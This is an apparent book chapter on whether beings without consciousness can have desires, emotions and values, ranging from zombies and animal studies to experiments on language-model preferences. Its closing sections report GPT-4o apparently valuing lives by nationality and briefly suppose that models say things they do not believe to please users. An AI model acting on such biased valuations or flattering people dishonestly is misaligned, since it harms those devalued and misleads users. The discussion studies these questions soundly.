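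Finally, even philosophers who accept phenomenal intentionality need not accept premise 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard theory covers all *actual* intentional states and allows that there could be others that have nothing to do with consciousness. Zombies are only possible beings, so the standard theory doesn't rule out that they have thoughts. In Kriegel's more permissive version, an unconscious state is about whatever an ideal interpreter would consciously take it to be about, and the interpreter need not be the creature that has the state. This seems to allow even a being that is never conscious to have states that are, derivatively, about things. A defender of premise 2 must say that an unconscious state gets its aboutness from the experiences of the being that has it.

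### Content from function or history

Philosophers such as Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan explain what a mental state is about without mentioning experience. They appeal to causal links, the information the state carries, or the function that evolution or learning has given it. A bacterium's sensor represents sugar because its function is to detect sugar, so it misrepresents its surroundings when another chemical triggers it. Similarly, a desire could be about food because its function is to get the animal to eat. Other theories explain a state's content by how it interacts with other states, for example by which conclusions a belief leads to.

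If a theory like this is correct, premise 2 is false, and a zombie with the right history can have desires. But suppose a functional duplicate of you formed by chance a moment ago. Its states would have no evolved or learned functions, so a purely historical theory implies that they are about nothing. The duplicate would then have no values, even if it were conscious.

Horgan and Tienson think this is absurd. They argue that a brain in a vat with your experiences would have thoughts about pictures and beer, whatever its connections to the outside world. They may well be right, but their argument shows only that aboutness doesn't always come from history. It could come from experience in the brain in the vat and from history in the bacterium.

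The philosopher Woodward objects more directly that causal relations alone can't make one thing about another, and calls this the "Real Problem" with such theories. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but the tree has no thoughts about its age. Dretske and Millikan can answer that the rings don't have the function of indicating age, so they can't misrepresent it. That explains how the rings differ from the bacterium's sensor, but not how the bacterium could think about anything. Perhaps a functional theory doesn't have to explain this. Someone who accepts one can grant that the sensor represents sugar and still deny that the bacterium thinks about sugar, because thinking might also require reasoning or memory.

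### What a zombie could think

Whether a zombie could think depends on whether we can explain thinking separately from consciousness. Smithies, in *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, illustrates this with Commander Data, the *Star Trek* android, who does everything we do but has a silicon brain. If we define thinking by what it does and consciousness by what it is like, Data thinks, but he may or may not be conscious. If we define both by what they do, he thinks and is conscious, and a functional zombie is impossible. If we define thinking by its connection to experience, and Data has no experiences, he doesn't think.

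Smithies defends a definition of the last kind, but rejects premise 2. He thinks unconscious processing in ordinary people shows that aboutness doesn't depend on consciousness. In the Titchener illusion, people misjudge the size of a coin, but when they reach for it, they open their fingers to the right width. According to the neuroscientists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale, one stream of visual processing produces the mistaken experience while another, unconscious stream guides the hand. We know that the second stream represents the coin's true size from the hand's movement, not from the person's experience.

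The people who reach for the coin are conscious, so the experiment doesn't directly show that a creature that is never conscious could represent anything. Smithies uses it to argue that if the content of the unconscious state depends only on its role in guiding the hand, that content would remain even if the person's conscious life were removed. Bees and desert ants may be examples of representation without consciousness, since they navigate by representing their surroundings, and it is an open question whether they are conscious.

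Searle would describe all this as brain mechanisms that work as if they represented something. Smithies replies, much as List does about agency, that we can't explain such abilities without mentioning what the states represent. It also isn't enough to say that the states would count as representations if they could produce some experience. Martin Davies imagines that our unconscious knowledge of grammar tends to make us itch, but the itching wouldn't be what makes it knowledge of grammar.

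On Smithies's account, a zombie has states that are about things and that guide what it does, but it has no beliefs, because he thinks a belief must be able to give its owner reasons. You can be called unreasonable for believing something against the evidence, but it makes no sense to call your visual system unreasonable for computing the wrong size for a coin. Smithies explains the difference by saying that beliefs are dispositions to make conscious judgements, while the states of the visual system are not.

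Another proposal is that beliefs differ from states of the visual system because they combine freely with one another. Smithies tests this with an example adapted from Stephen Stich. Suppose you believe that if a certain rule governs English grammar, then Chomsky is mistaken. Without your knowing it, the part of your brain that processes language stores that rule. Unlike most such states, the stored rule combines with your beliefs, and you conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. You still wouldn't be disposed to judge that the rule is correct. Smithies thinks your conclusion would be irrational because you couldn't recognise any reason for drawing it.

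That verdict seems right, but in the example you can't consciously judge that the rule is correct, and you also can't state it, question it or check it against other evidence. A zombie could state, question and check its own beliefs, so the example doesn't show whether reasons depend on experience or only on being available for reasoning and report.

If Smithies is right, whether a zombie can have values depends on what valuing is. A zombie couldn't value honesty by believing that honesty is good, but it could still have an unconscious state that represented telling the truth and led it to do so. Chalmers once suggested the word "pseudobelief" for a state that is like belief in most important respects but is defined without reference to consciousness, and we could speak of "pseudovalues" in the same way. Smithies agrees that little depends on which states we call beliefs. The important question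 is whether only states connected to experience can play certain roles, such as giving reasons.

### Acting for moral reasons

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a being without experiences could have reasons, including moral ones. Semler imagines engineers trying to build a robot that is a *moral agent*, meaning that it can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. They can give it any ability except consciousness. Semler discusses four capacities that the robot would need.

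The robot must act intentionally. On the standard theory, this means that its beliefs, desires and intentions cause what it does in the right way. Semler argues that none of these has to be conscious.

**Moral concepts.** The robot must have concepts such as wrongness and pain. It can't know what pain feels like, but it can know that people in pain want the pain to stop and that causing pain is bad. Raffaele Rodogno objects that someone who has never had moral emotions can't fully grasp wrongness, just as a blind person can't fully grasp redness. Semler replies that nobody grasps every aspect of a concept, and that a blind person can still know a great deal about red, including that people associate it with anger.

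To be responsive to moral reasons, the robot must notice what matters morally, count it for or against an action, and act accordingly. Suppose Aleks can take a quick path home and injure a bystander, or a slow path and hurt nobody. He has to notice the danger to the bystander, treat it as a reason to take the slow path, and be able to change his plans because of it. Carissa Véliz objects that moral agents must also *feel* the pull of such reasons. Semler answers that people sometimes follow their moral reasoning without that feeling, and that feelings can also mislead us.

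The robot must have moral understanding, which means understanding why an action is wrong. Semler follows Alison Hills in explaining this as a set of abilities, including following someone else's explanation, giving one in your own words, and reaching the right conclusion about a similar case. A person who has never been a refugee can understand why being one matters morally. Véliz would reply that this person at least knows what suffering is like. Semler concedes that the people in such examples are conscious, and that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. But Semler thinks that defenders of a consciousness requirement must explain why a little experience makes such a difference.

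A robot with all four capacities would help a stranger because it believed helping was right and wanted to do what was right. It would be odd to deny that such a robot valued doing right. But whether a robot could have this value depends on whether it could have beliefs and desires, so Semler's argument about action needs the closest examination.

### From unfelt desires to a being that never feels

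Semler says it is enough to show that some beliefs, desires and intentions don't involve consciousness, and gives examples involving ordinary people. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and relies on this when she packs her passport for Zurich, but believing it doesn't feel like anything. Thea wants a marker to write on a whiteboard because she wants to share what she knows. Both desires can occur without any feeling. Ambre intends to raise her arm and may not even notice that she intends it.

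This is enough to show that not every desire has to be felt. But Semler sets out to show that a being could have the *capacity* for moral agency without ever being conscious, and criticises earlier writers for showing only that people sometimes exercise this capacity unconsciously. The examples of Kaitlyn, Thea and Ambre have the same limitation. Searle and Smithies can accept all of them. They think Kaitlyn's unfelt belief is a belief because she could consciously judge that Switzerland is a country, which the robot could never do.

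A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, but it must be able to break. So glasses that never broke don't show that something unbreakable is fragile. If desires are dispositions to have certain experiences, Thea's unfelt desire is like the unbroken glass, and the robot is like something unbreakable.

Semler also argues against theories that define desire by pleasure. If getting what you want causes pleasure, then the pleasure can't be the desire, because causes are distinct from their effects. This works against anyone who identifies a desire with the pleasure of satisfying it, but not against Strawson or Smithies, who identify desire with a disposition to feel pleasure. Fragility, similarly, is a disposition to break even though breaking is an effect of it.

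Semler's better argument is that experience plays no part in the most popular theories of belief, or in the popular theory that defines desire by its role in producing action. Unlike the examples, these theories apply directly to a being that is never conscious. If one of them is right, the robot can believe that helping is good and want to help. But a defender of the consciousness requirement rejects these theories because leaving out experience would let a zombie have desires. Citing them therefore won't persuade someone who doesn't already accept them.

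To settle the matter by example, we would need a being that everyone agrees has desires and is never conscious. Corporations are probably never conscious, but people disagree about whether they literally want anything. Bees look for nectar, but they may be conscious.

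## Unconscious emotion, and what valuing behaviour shows about experience

We readily accept that Kaitlyn has an unfelt belief about Switzerland, but an unfelt emotion sounds like a contradiction. William James thought that an emotion is a perception of changes in one's own body, and that without the feeling, nothing of the emotion would be left. Freud thought that we can be unaware of what causes an emotion, but not of the emotion itself. If they are right, a being without experience has no emotions, and so has no values on any account of valuing that requires emotions.

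In *Unconscious Emotion*, Winkielman and Berridge defend the opposite view, that an emotional reaction can go unfelt even by someone who is paying attention to their feelings and trying to describe them correctly. Few people doubt the weaker claim that emotions can have unnoticed causes. For example, people with a phobia of snakes may report feeling worse after pictures of snakes appear too briefly for them to see.

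### Smiles nobody saw

Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, tested this on 39 undergraduates. The students judged whether faces on a screen were male or female. Just before each face, a happy, neutral or angry one appeared for 16 milliseconds. After eight trials, the students poured themselves a lemon-lime drink and drank as much as they liked. They also rated how pleasant and how aroused they felt, some before the drink and some after.

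The hidden faces made a large difference to thirsty students. The researchers estimated that a thirsty student would pour 79 ml after happy faces, 58 ml after neutral ones and 37 ml after angry ones, and would drink 46, 29 and 12 ml. The faces had no reliable effect on students who weren't thirsty. They didn't significantly change students' reported mood, and thirsty students even rated their mood slightly lower after happy faces than after angry ones. When later asked which of two faces had just flashed up, students were right 51.6 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

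In a second study, 29 students took one sip of the drink and rated it. Thirsty students who did this right after the faces were shown would pay an estimated 38 cents for a can if the faces had been happy, and 10 cents if they had been angry. Their answers to 20 questions about their current emotions showed no matching change.

Winkielman and colleagues think the faces probably worked by causing an emotion rather than by conveying a message, such as a smile meaning "go ahead", because thirst strengthened the effect and hunger didn't. The faces also changed how much of the drink people wanted without changing how sweet or delicious they said it was. But these were small studies, and the effect was short-lived. When the same students later saw faces of the opposite kind, these made no significant difference.

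Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018), in *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, ran a similar experiment with 50 students. Some saw the emotional faces for 10 milliseconds and others for 200, which is long enough to see them. The students drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, averaging 34 versus 27 grams for the brief faces and 41 versus 32 grams for the visible ones. This result comes from a test that combined both groups, and there was no significant difference between them. Thirst strengthened the effect on drinking but not on pouring. Pleasant and unpleasant words didn't have the same effect as faces, and thirsty students drank less after pleasant words.

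Reported mood again stayed the same, though the more detailed emotion ratings were lost because of an error. Winkielman and Gogolushko call any conclusion about unconscious emotion from such experiments tentative, because mood may have changed without being detected. So the follow-up is stronger evidence that faces affect drinking than that they do so without any feeling.

### Unfelt or only unnoticed

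Mogensen cites an objection from the philosophers Demian Whiting and Jonathan Birch that the faces may have caused conscious feelings too faint or too brief for the students to notice. Winkielman and colleagues reply that the reactions can't have been weak, because they changed how much people poured and drank.

This reply assumes that a large effect on behaviour needs a strong feeling. But people rarely think hard about how much to pour, so a slight, brief pleasant feeling might be enough to change the amount. An earlier experiment has a similar limitation. The experimenters warned people that music or hidden pictures might be influencing their feelings, and told them to disregard those feelings when rating Chinese characters. Such warnings usually stop a mood from affecting people's judgements, yet unseen happy faces still raised the ratings and angry ones lowered them. This is good evidence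 that people hadn't noticed a change in mood, but not that they felt nothing, because people can't disregard a feeling they haven't noticed.

Zhang and Winkielman (2026), in *How do Faces Influence Behavior?*, suggest another way to read the 2005 results. The faces may have changed how the drink seemed to the students, much as parents see charm as a quality of their baby rather than a feeling of their own. The students would then have experienced something positive in the look or taste of the drink, which questions about mood would miss. This reading fits the prices they were willing to pay, but fits less well with their unchanged ratings of deliciousness.

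Studies of the brain raise the same difficulty. Zhang and Winkielman describe an experiment in which electrical stimulation of the amygdala, a structure involved in fear, produced bodily signs of emotion, such as a faster heartbeat, in eight people, only one of whom reported feeling afraid. Winkielman and Berridge point out that babies born without a cortex make pleased faces at sugar and disgusted faces at bitter tastes. But the question at issue is whether a racing heart without a feeling of fear is an emotion, and we don't know that these babies feel nothing. We have fairly good evidence that affective reactions can influence people who can't report them, but much weaker evidence that those reactions are unfelt.

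### Learning about symbols one can't see

On Schroeder's theory, wanting something is a matter of learning from reward. If people could learn this way from things they weren't aware of, that would give some support to the idea that people can want things without feeling it.

*Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues, 2008) seemed to show that people can learn the value of symbols they can't consciously see. On each trial, 20 people were shown a symbol for 33 or 50 milliseconds, hidden between two scrambled images. They then chose between a safe response and a risky one. The risky response won them £1 after one symbol, lost them £1 after another, and did nothing after a third. Because they couldn't see the symbols, the researchers told them to follow their intuition. By the end they were choosing correctly 63 per cent of the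 time. They won £7.50 on average, whereas guessing would have won them nothing. When they later saw the symbols clearly, they liked the winning ones more than the losing ones.

The researchers modelled these choices with a simple learning rule:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. If a symbol starts with a value of 0 and α is 0.1, a win of £1 raises its value to 0.1, and a second win raises it to 0.19. Activity in the ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward system, followed the values this rule predicted.

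The participants could see the money they won and lost, so they may well have felt pleased or annoyed. Even if we accept the result, it shows only that a symbol can acquire value without anyone seeing it, not that a reward can work without anyone enjoying it.

Later experiments cast doubt on the result itself. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, found such learning only when people attended to the place where the symbol appeared. Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, used a more sensitive version of the 2008 task and a second method with a different kind of reward. Both experiments gave evidence that people learned nothing from symbols they couldn't see.

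Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024) report in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding* that the 2008 effect has failed to replicate in several studies. In their own experiment, they measured how well people distinguished good symbols from bad ones, on a scale where 0 means not at all. The 25 people in the final analysis scored 2.90 when they could see the symbols and 0.03 when they couldn't. The score of 0.03 was about 17 times more likely if people had learned nothing than if they had learned as much as the researchers assumed in their model of learning. People who had learned from visible symbols also couldn't use that knowledge once the symbols were hidden.

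Even habits seem to need awareness. In *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025) trained people for 400 trials to accept some symbols and reject others. When the researchers hid the symbols, the 75 people in the analysis did no better than chance and showed no tendency to follow their habits.

The results may differ partly because some people in the earlier study glimpsed the symbols. Pessiglione and colleagues excluded two people who could describe parts of them, and both had won unusually large amounts. The 2024 study was stricter, because it discarded every trial on which someone correctly judged whether the symbol was symmetrical and had even a hunch that they were right.

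So people probably can't learn what to approach and avoid from things they aren't aware of, though this may be partly because a hidden symbol gives the brain less information. The finding also doesn't show that learning from reward requires consciousness in general. A few lines of computer code can apply the learning rule above and presumably feel nothing, and a zombie would learn from visible symbols exactly as its conscious twin does.

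### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen uses the evidence for unconscious emotion to argue that a being without any experiences could have attitudinal desires, the kind that involve finding things appealing. In outline, the argument is:

1. An attitudinal desire for something involves positive affect towards it, or a disposition to have such affect.
2. Affect can occur without consciousness.
3. So attitudinal desire can occur without consciousness.
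4. So a being with no capacity for experience could have attitudinal desires.

The first premise is plausible because it explains why finding something appealing can take such different forms, from excitement about a party to quiet contentment about going home. It also accounts naturally for aversion, which would involve negative affect instead. The philosopher Eden Lin agrees that to desire something in this sense is partly to feel a certain way about it, but takes the feeling to be conscious. Mogensen thinks that "feeling positively" about something may just mean having a positive emotion towards it, and that this leaves open whether the emotion is conscious.

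One could object that positive affect is simply affect that feels good. Mogensen answers that an emotion's valence can't be the same thing as how pleasant it feels, because people seem to enjoy being frightened by horror films even though their fear is still a negative emotion. This isn't decisive, because perhaps the fear feels bad and they enjoy the film itself.

The second premise is the weakest because it can be read in two ways. On the first reading, someone who has feelings can also have affect that they don't feel, and the drink experiments give this some support. On the second, which step 4 requires, something that never feels anything can have affect. Experiments on undergraduates can't show this, because undergraduates have feelings. A defender of the consciousness requirement can say that a student's reaction to an unseen smile counts as affect only because the student is able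 to feel pleased. Semler's examples of unfelt beliefs and desires also leave open whether something that never feels anything could have them.

A theory of emotion by the philosopher Jesse Prinz, which Mogensen discusses, might close this gap. On Prinz's theory, an emotion registers changes in the body, such as a racing heart, and in doing so tracks things that matter to us, such as danger or loss. Neither registering nor tracking seems to require experience. If Prinz is right, then when a dog snarls at a zombie and the zombie's brain registers its racing heart, the zombie is afraid.

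On this theory, not everything that pursues a goal has emotions. Corporations and chatbots, for example, have no heartbeat to register. But Mogensen suspects that theories like this describe how emotions arise in animals and may not cover every possible emotion.

Mogensen admits that Prinz's theory is controversial, and has only modest confidence in the view that emotions don't depend on consciousness. Researchers also have no experimental evidence of strong unconscious emotions, because they haven't tried to induce terror with hidden pictures. Mogensen mentions a driver who fights to control a skidding car and realises only afterwards how frightened they were, but the driver may have felt the fear all along and been too busy to think about it.

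### Crabs, bees and flies

Valuing behaviour could be a sign of feeling even if valuing doesn't consist in feeling. Some of the best-known evidence comes from animals that give up one good thing for another.

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer some kinds of shell to others. The biologists Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Crabs were more likely to leave if they were in a less preferred kind of shell. When the researchers offered a new shell to crabs that had stayed, those that had been shocked moved into it more quickly than those that hadn't. A simple reflex would have made a crab leave whatever shell it was in, and would not have affected its behaviour after the shock ended.

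Matilda Gibbons and colleagues gave bumblebees a similar choice. Some feeders were uncomfortably hot, at 55 degrees, but always contained a 40 per cent sugar solution. When the cool feeders were just as sweet, the bees tended to avoid the hot ones. The weaker the solution in the cool feeders, the more the bees fed from the hot ones. They could tell the feeders apart by colour, so they seemed to be weighing what they had learned about each one, probably in the brain.

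Flies show something like lasting fear. In an experiment Mogensen describes, a shadow passed over fruit flies as if a predator were approaching. The more often it passed, the more they ran and hopped, and they took tens of seconds to calm down. The shadow also affected whether hungry flies stayed near food or returned to it. In another study, flies given diazepam, which reduces anxiety in people, were more willing to explore open spaces.

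Mogensen accepts that we can't be confident that flies are conscious, but thinks they might have emotions anyway. In the shadow experiment, the flies' state grew with the threat, lasted after the threat had gone, and changed several kinds of behaviour. Such a state does much of what fear does, whether or not it feels like anything to the fly.

### The common currency argument

The crab and the bee compare very different things. A shock has nothing obvious in common with a good shell, and neither does heat with sugar. The physiologist Michel Cabanac argued that pleasure makes such comparisons possible by acting as a *common currency*. Applied to the bees, the argument goes roughly like this:

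1. To trade heat against sugar sensibly, a bee must measure both on a single scale.
2. In people, that scale is felt pleasure and displeasure.
3. So the bee probably feels pleasure and displeasure too.

The second premise fits ordinary experience. Someone deciding whether to leave a warm bed for breakfast imagines both options and notices which is more appealing. But this doesn't show that people compare options by how they feel, because the brain may compare them unconsciously and produce the feeling as a result.

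The argument's main weakness is that a single scale doesn't have to be felt. Suppose a program scores each feeder by its percentage of sugar and subtracts 15 points if the feeder is hot. A hot feeder with 40 per cent sugar scores 25, so the program chooses it over a cool feeder with 10 per cent, but not over a cool feeder with 40 per cent. This reproduces the broad pattern of the bees' choices with one subtraction, yet nobody would think the program enjoys sugar, even if we called the score "pleasure".

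Bacteria seem to do something similar. In the 1970s the biologists Julius Adler and Wung-Wai Tso exposed bacteria to a chemical that attracts them and another that repels them, and the direction they moved depended on how strong each chemical was. If trading one thing off against another required felt pleasure, bacteria would have it too. Someone who accepts biopsychism may welcome this conclusion, but most people who appeal to trade-offs want to distinguish bees from bacteria.

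A bee may not even need to weigh heat and sugar on a single scale. It could follow the rule "avoid hot feeders unless the cool ones are nearly tasteless", which doesn't require comparing the two directly. The bees' behaviour changed gradually, which is evidence against such a crude rule, though several rules together could produce a gradual change.

### How much the behaviour shows

Trade-offs could still be evidence that an animal feels something, even though the reply to the common currency argument shows that they don't prove it. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely an animal is to make trade-offs if it has feelings than if it doesn't. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that crabs have feelings, and that they are three times as likely to make these trade-offs if they do. Learning that crabs make them should raise your estimate to about 43 per cent.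 If crabs are equally likely to make them with or without feelings, your estimate shouldn't change.

These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Birch suggests looking first for things that people do more easily when they are conscious of a stimulus. The experiments on hidden symbols test one candidate, learning what to approach and avoid. If people can learn this only from things they are aware of, then an animal that learns in the same way may be aware of things too. The inference is stronger for a rat, whose brain is fairly similar to ours, than for a bee, whose brain may do the same job differently. The inference also supports only awareness of some kind. An animal could see a symbol consciously and, like a Vulcan, feel neither good nor bad about what the symbol predicts.

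### Behaviour learned from human writing

The evidence is much weaker when an AI system has learned from human writing. Suppose a chatbot says that a task is distressing and offers to give up points in a game to avoid it. People have written a great deal about distress, including what they would sacrifice to escape it. A program trained to predict what people write will tend to give similar answers whether or not it feels anything, so its answers should hardly change our estimate of whether it does.

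Birch and the philosopher Kristin Andrews call this the *gaming problem*. A system can meet our tests for feeling because its training included examples of the behaviour we test for, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. An actor who screams on stage isn't lying, but the scream isn't good evidence of pain, because the actor would follow the script whether or not they were in pain.

A hermit crab may abandon a poor shell after a shock but stay in a good one. Hermit crabs don't learn from human writing about pain, so we can't explain this behaviour as copying us. Feeling is therefore one explanation we have to take seriously, along with calculation without feeling.

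A chatbot's denial that it has feelings is as uninformative as the complaint, for the same reason. Human writing contains many claims that machines feel nothing, and companies can train their models to produce such denials.

Copying is less of a problem if we only want to know what a system prefers. A child who picks up a taste for olives from her parents really likes olives. Similarly, if a language model consistently gives up one thing to get another, it may have a preference even though it learned the pattern from us.

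## Telling genuine values from ascribed ones: the case of language models

A child who likes olives keeps choosing them when the menu changes, whoever taught her to like them. We can test by experiment whether a language model's preferences persist in the same way. But we first need to decide what to look for, because it is easy to read values into a system that talks fluently about what matters to it.

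The tests that philosophers and AI researchers have suggested come down to five criteria, each of which guards against a different mistake.

- *Stability*: the system favours what it values however we word the question, and in many different situations. Otherwise we might mistake an accident of our wording for a value.
- *Inner cause*: some state inside the system stands for what it values, and this state produces the behaviour. Otherwise good behaviour could fool us when there is nothing of the right kind behind it.
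- *Flexible pursuit*: the system gives up some things to get others, and tries a new method when the old one fails. This rules out fixed routines that happen to have good results.
- *Endorsement*: the system stands by what it pursues when it reflects. The unwilling addict's craving fails this test.
- *Ownership*: the goal belongs to the system, and not just to whoever made or uses it. Without this condition, a guided missile would share the values of the army that fired it.

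None of the five mentions experience, so we can apply them to language models without deciding whether the models are conscious. Someone who thinks values require consciousness can accept all five and still say they are not enough.

### Preferences that form a ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders, in case a model simply liked to say "A". Then they looked for utilities that would fit the answers, using this formula:

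P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much the utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 1 and a goldfish 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The fraction is 1, so the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time.

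Such utilities fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse. The largest models had them less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with a quarter of the time for a system that chose at random between each pair of three outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

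We can fit a utility function to a rock if we let utility depend on entire histories. But these utilities were assigned to 500 particular outcomes, so the fit could have failed, and it was noticeably worse for small models. The results are evidence that large models choose in an orderly way. Some of the rankings were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

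### When the format changes the answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that GPT-4o ranked lives by nationality only because the experiment forced it to choose. They asked it to compare lives from 11 countries, two countries at a time. It again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but when a five-point scale offered "No preference" as the midpoint, it chose that every time.

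One explanation is that GPT-4o has no preference and the forced choice revealed only how it breaks ties, as a person with two identical biscuits may always take the one on the left. But a neutral answer could also hide a preference, since developers train their models to give even-handed answers, and a prejudiced person might also tick the middle box. We can't tell from either format alone which answer to believe. Making one option slightly better would help. A free dinner in Rome should lead someone who is indifferent between Rome and Paris to choose Rome, but it won't sway someone who much prefers Paris.

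Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries. But differences between countries aren't quite the right comparison. People's answers also shift with the wording of a survey, and we don't conclude that they value nothing. We would need to know how far the same changes move one person's answers.

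In another test, the models rated pairs of cover letters that differed in tone. For example, one letter might sound more individualistic and the other more concerned with the group. The ratings shifted on three of six cultural dimensions when the prompt gave the model the role of a job applicant or career coach instead of a hiring manager. None of these roles seems to call for a different view of what makes a good letter.

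Later studies also found instability. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) held the content of moral scenarios constant and varied only the framing of the prompt. Models contradicted themselves at rates from nearly zero to 78 per cent. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were inconsistent when predicting the emoji in a tweet but highly consistent in mathematics. The emoji result is weak evidence about values, because someone with firm values could also be unsure which emoji fits a tweet.

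### Making the better option better still

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a version of the free-dinner test. If you prefer protecting a forest to building a museum, you should also prefer protecting a larger forest to building the same museum. They took outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues used and turned each into a "ladder" of seven versions, from least to most attractive. People and another AI model then checked the ladders, and 100 remained.

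They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. For each ladder and unrelated outcome, a model passed if it chose each better version at least as often as any worse one. Across 16 model set-ups, the average pass rate was 59.5 per cent. The highest was 80.1 per cent, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 when it reasoned before answering, and the lowest was 10.1 per cent, from a model trained only to predict text.

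When the models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. A model might therefore prefer the smaller forest to the museum and the larger forest to the smaller one, yet prefer the museum to the larger forest.

Size didn't reliably help, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues had found. The table gives the pass rates for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

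| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict. One stray answer in 20 can make a model fail a whole ladder, and people might not pass every time either. By a looser measure, the models' choices came close to rising steadily with each step. Ajayi and colleagues could also predict new choices better when they took the steps into account. So the models respond to how good an option is, though they don't have a precise ranking.

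Models that reasoned passed 89 per cent of the time on questions about life and species but only 39 per cent on questions about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in the writing they were trained on. A person can also be certain that cruelty is wrong but undecided about religion. It may therefore be more useful to ask which values a model has than whether it has any.

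### Many characters or one

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest that the instability arises because a conversation with a language model is a kind of role play. The model has learned to continue texts by many different people, so it can play many characters. In their example, a model playing twenty questions says that it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If we regenerate its final reply, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it never settled on one. In the same way, it may not have settled on any values.

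In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They sketch two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a new agent, so that one wants to win at chess while another only wants to write a good poem. Or perhaps the model has a single goal in every conversation, such as pleasing the user, and often says things it doesn't believe.

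A wish to please would explain why a model agrees with users who have opposite opinions, but not why its answer changes when we reverse the order of the options, since that change pleases nobody. The idea that each conversation creates a new agent can accommodate such changes. It resembles Mises's claim that people who seem inconsistent simply have a new scale of values. But if a new agent can explain every inconsistency, no experiment could show that these agents lack values. Valuing is also a lasting attitude, so an agent that exists only for a twenty-minute conversation has little time to value anything.

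The role-play objection also has a weakness. An actor can play a miser without being one because he has his own values, which we can see when he buys everyone a drink after the show. If a language model has no values behind its part, there are none to contrast with the character's. It becomes less clear what "only playing" means when developers train a model to play one character nearly all the time, and that character's concerns determine which emails the model sends and which requests it refuses. Ajayi and colleagues cite evidence that such characters correspond to stable states inside the model, which affect many kinds of behaviour.

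*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses two general strategies for denying that language models have minds. One is to point out that their abilities break down when the task changes slightly. The other is to explain their behaviour by how it arose, for instance from imitating human text. The paper finds neither decisive.

### What lies behind the behaviour

Ned Block imagined a machine that would pass any test of stability. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whatever we type, the machine finds a conversation on the list that began the same way as ours and prints the next line. If the programmers had an animal lover in mind, the machine will defend animals however we word our questions. But it never weighs one thing against another, and nothing in it responds to animals as such, so any concern for animals belongs to the programmers.

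Nobody could build this machine. If people could type only 100 different things at each turn, and had 50 turns, the list would need 10¹⁰⁰ branches, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An interpretationist can say that anything we actually meet that behaves so well must be doing more than looking up replies. But the example shows that good behaviour doesn't logically guarantee that it is.

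A less extreme version of the worry is that language models are like libraries or printing presses, and that their sentences have meaning only because of the people who wrote the text the models learned from. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend this idea up to a point, since even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from old words. They think it has difficulty explaining the names a model invents for new things. Suppose a model sets up a computer, names it Marigold, and later reports that Marigold is full. Nobody had used the word for that computer before, so its meaning can't come from earlier human writing. It could come from the model's intention to refer to the computer.

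One could object that "Marigold" refers to the computer only once a person reads the report and interprets it that way. Even if the model intends to refer to Marigold, intending to use a name falls far short of caring about anything. Lederman and Mahowald make no claims about consciousness, and they note that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires.

We can also look inside a model. In an experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, researchers trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. They then trained a *probe*, a separate program given only the model's internal activity, to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. The researchers had also left every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves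 out of the training data. The model played those games just as well, so unlike Block's machine, it wasn't looking up games it had seen.

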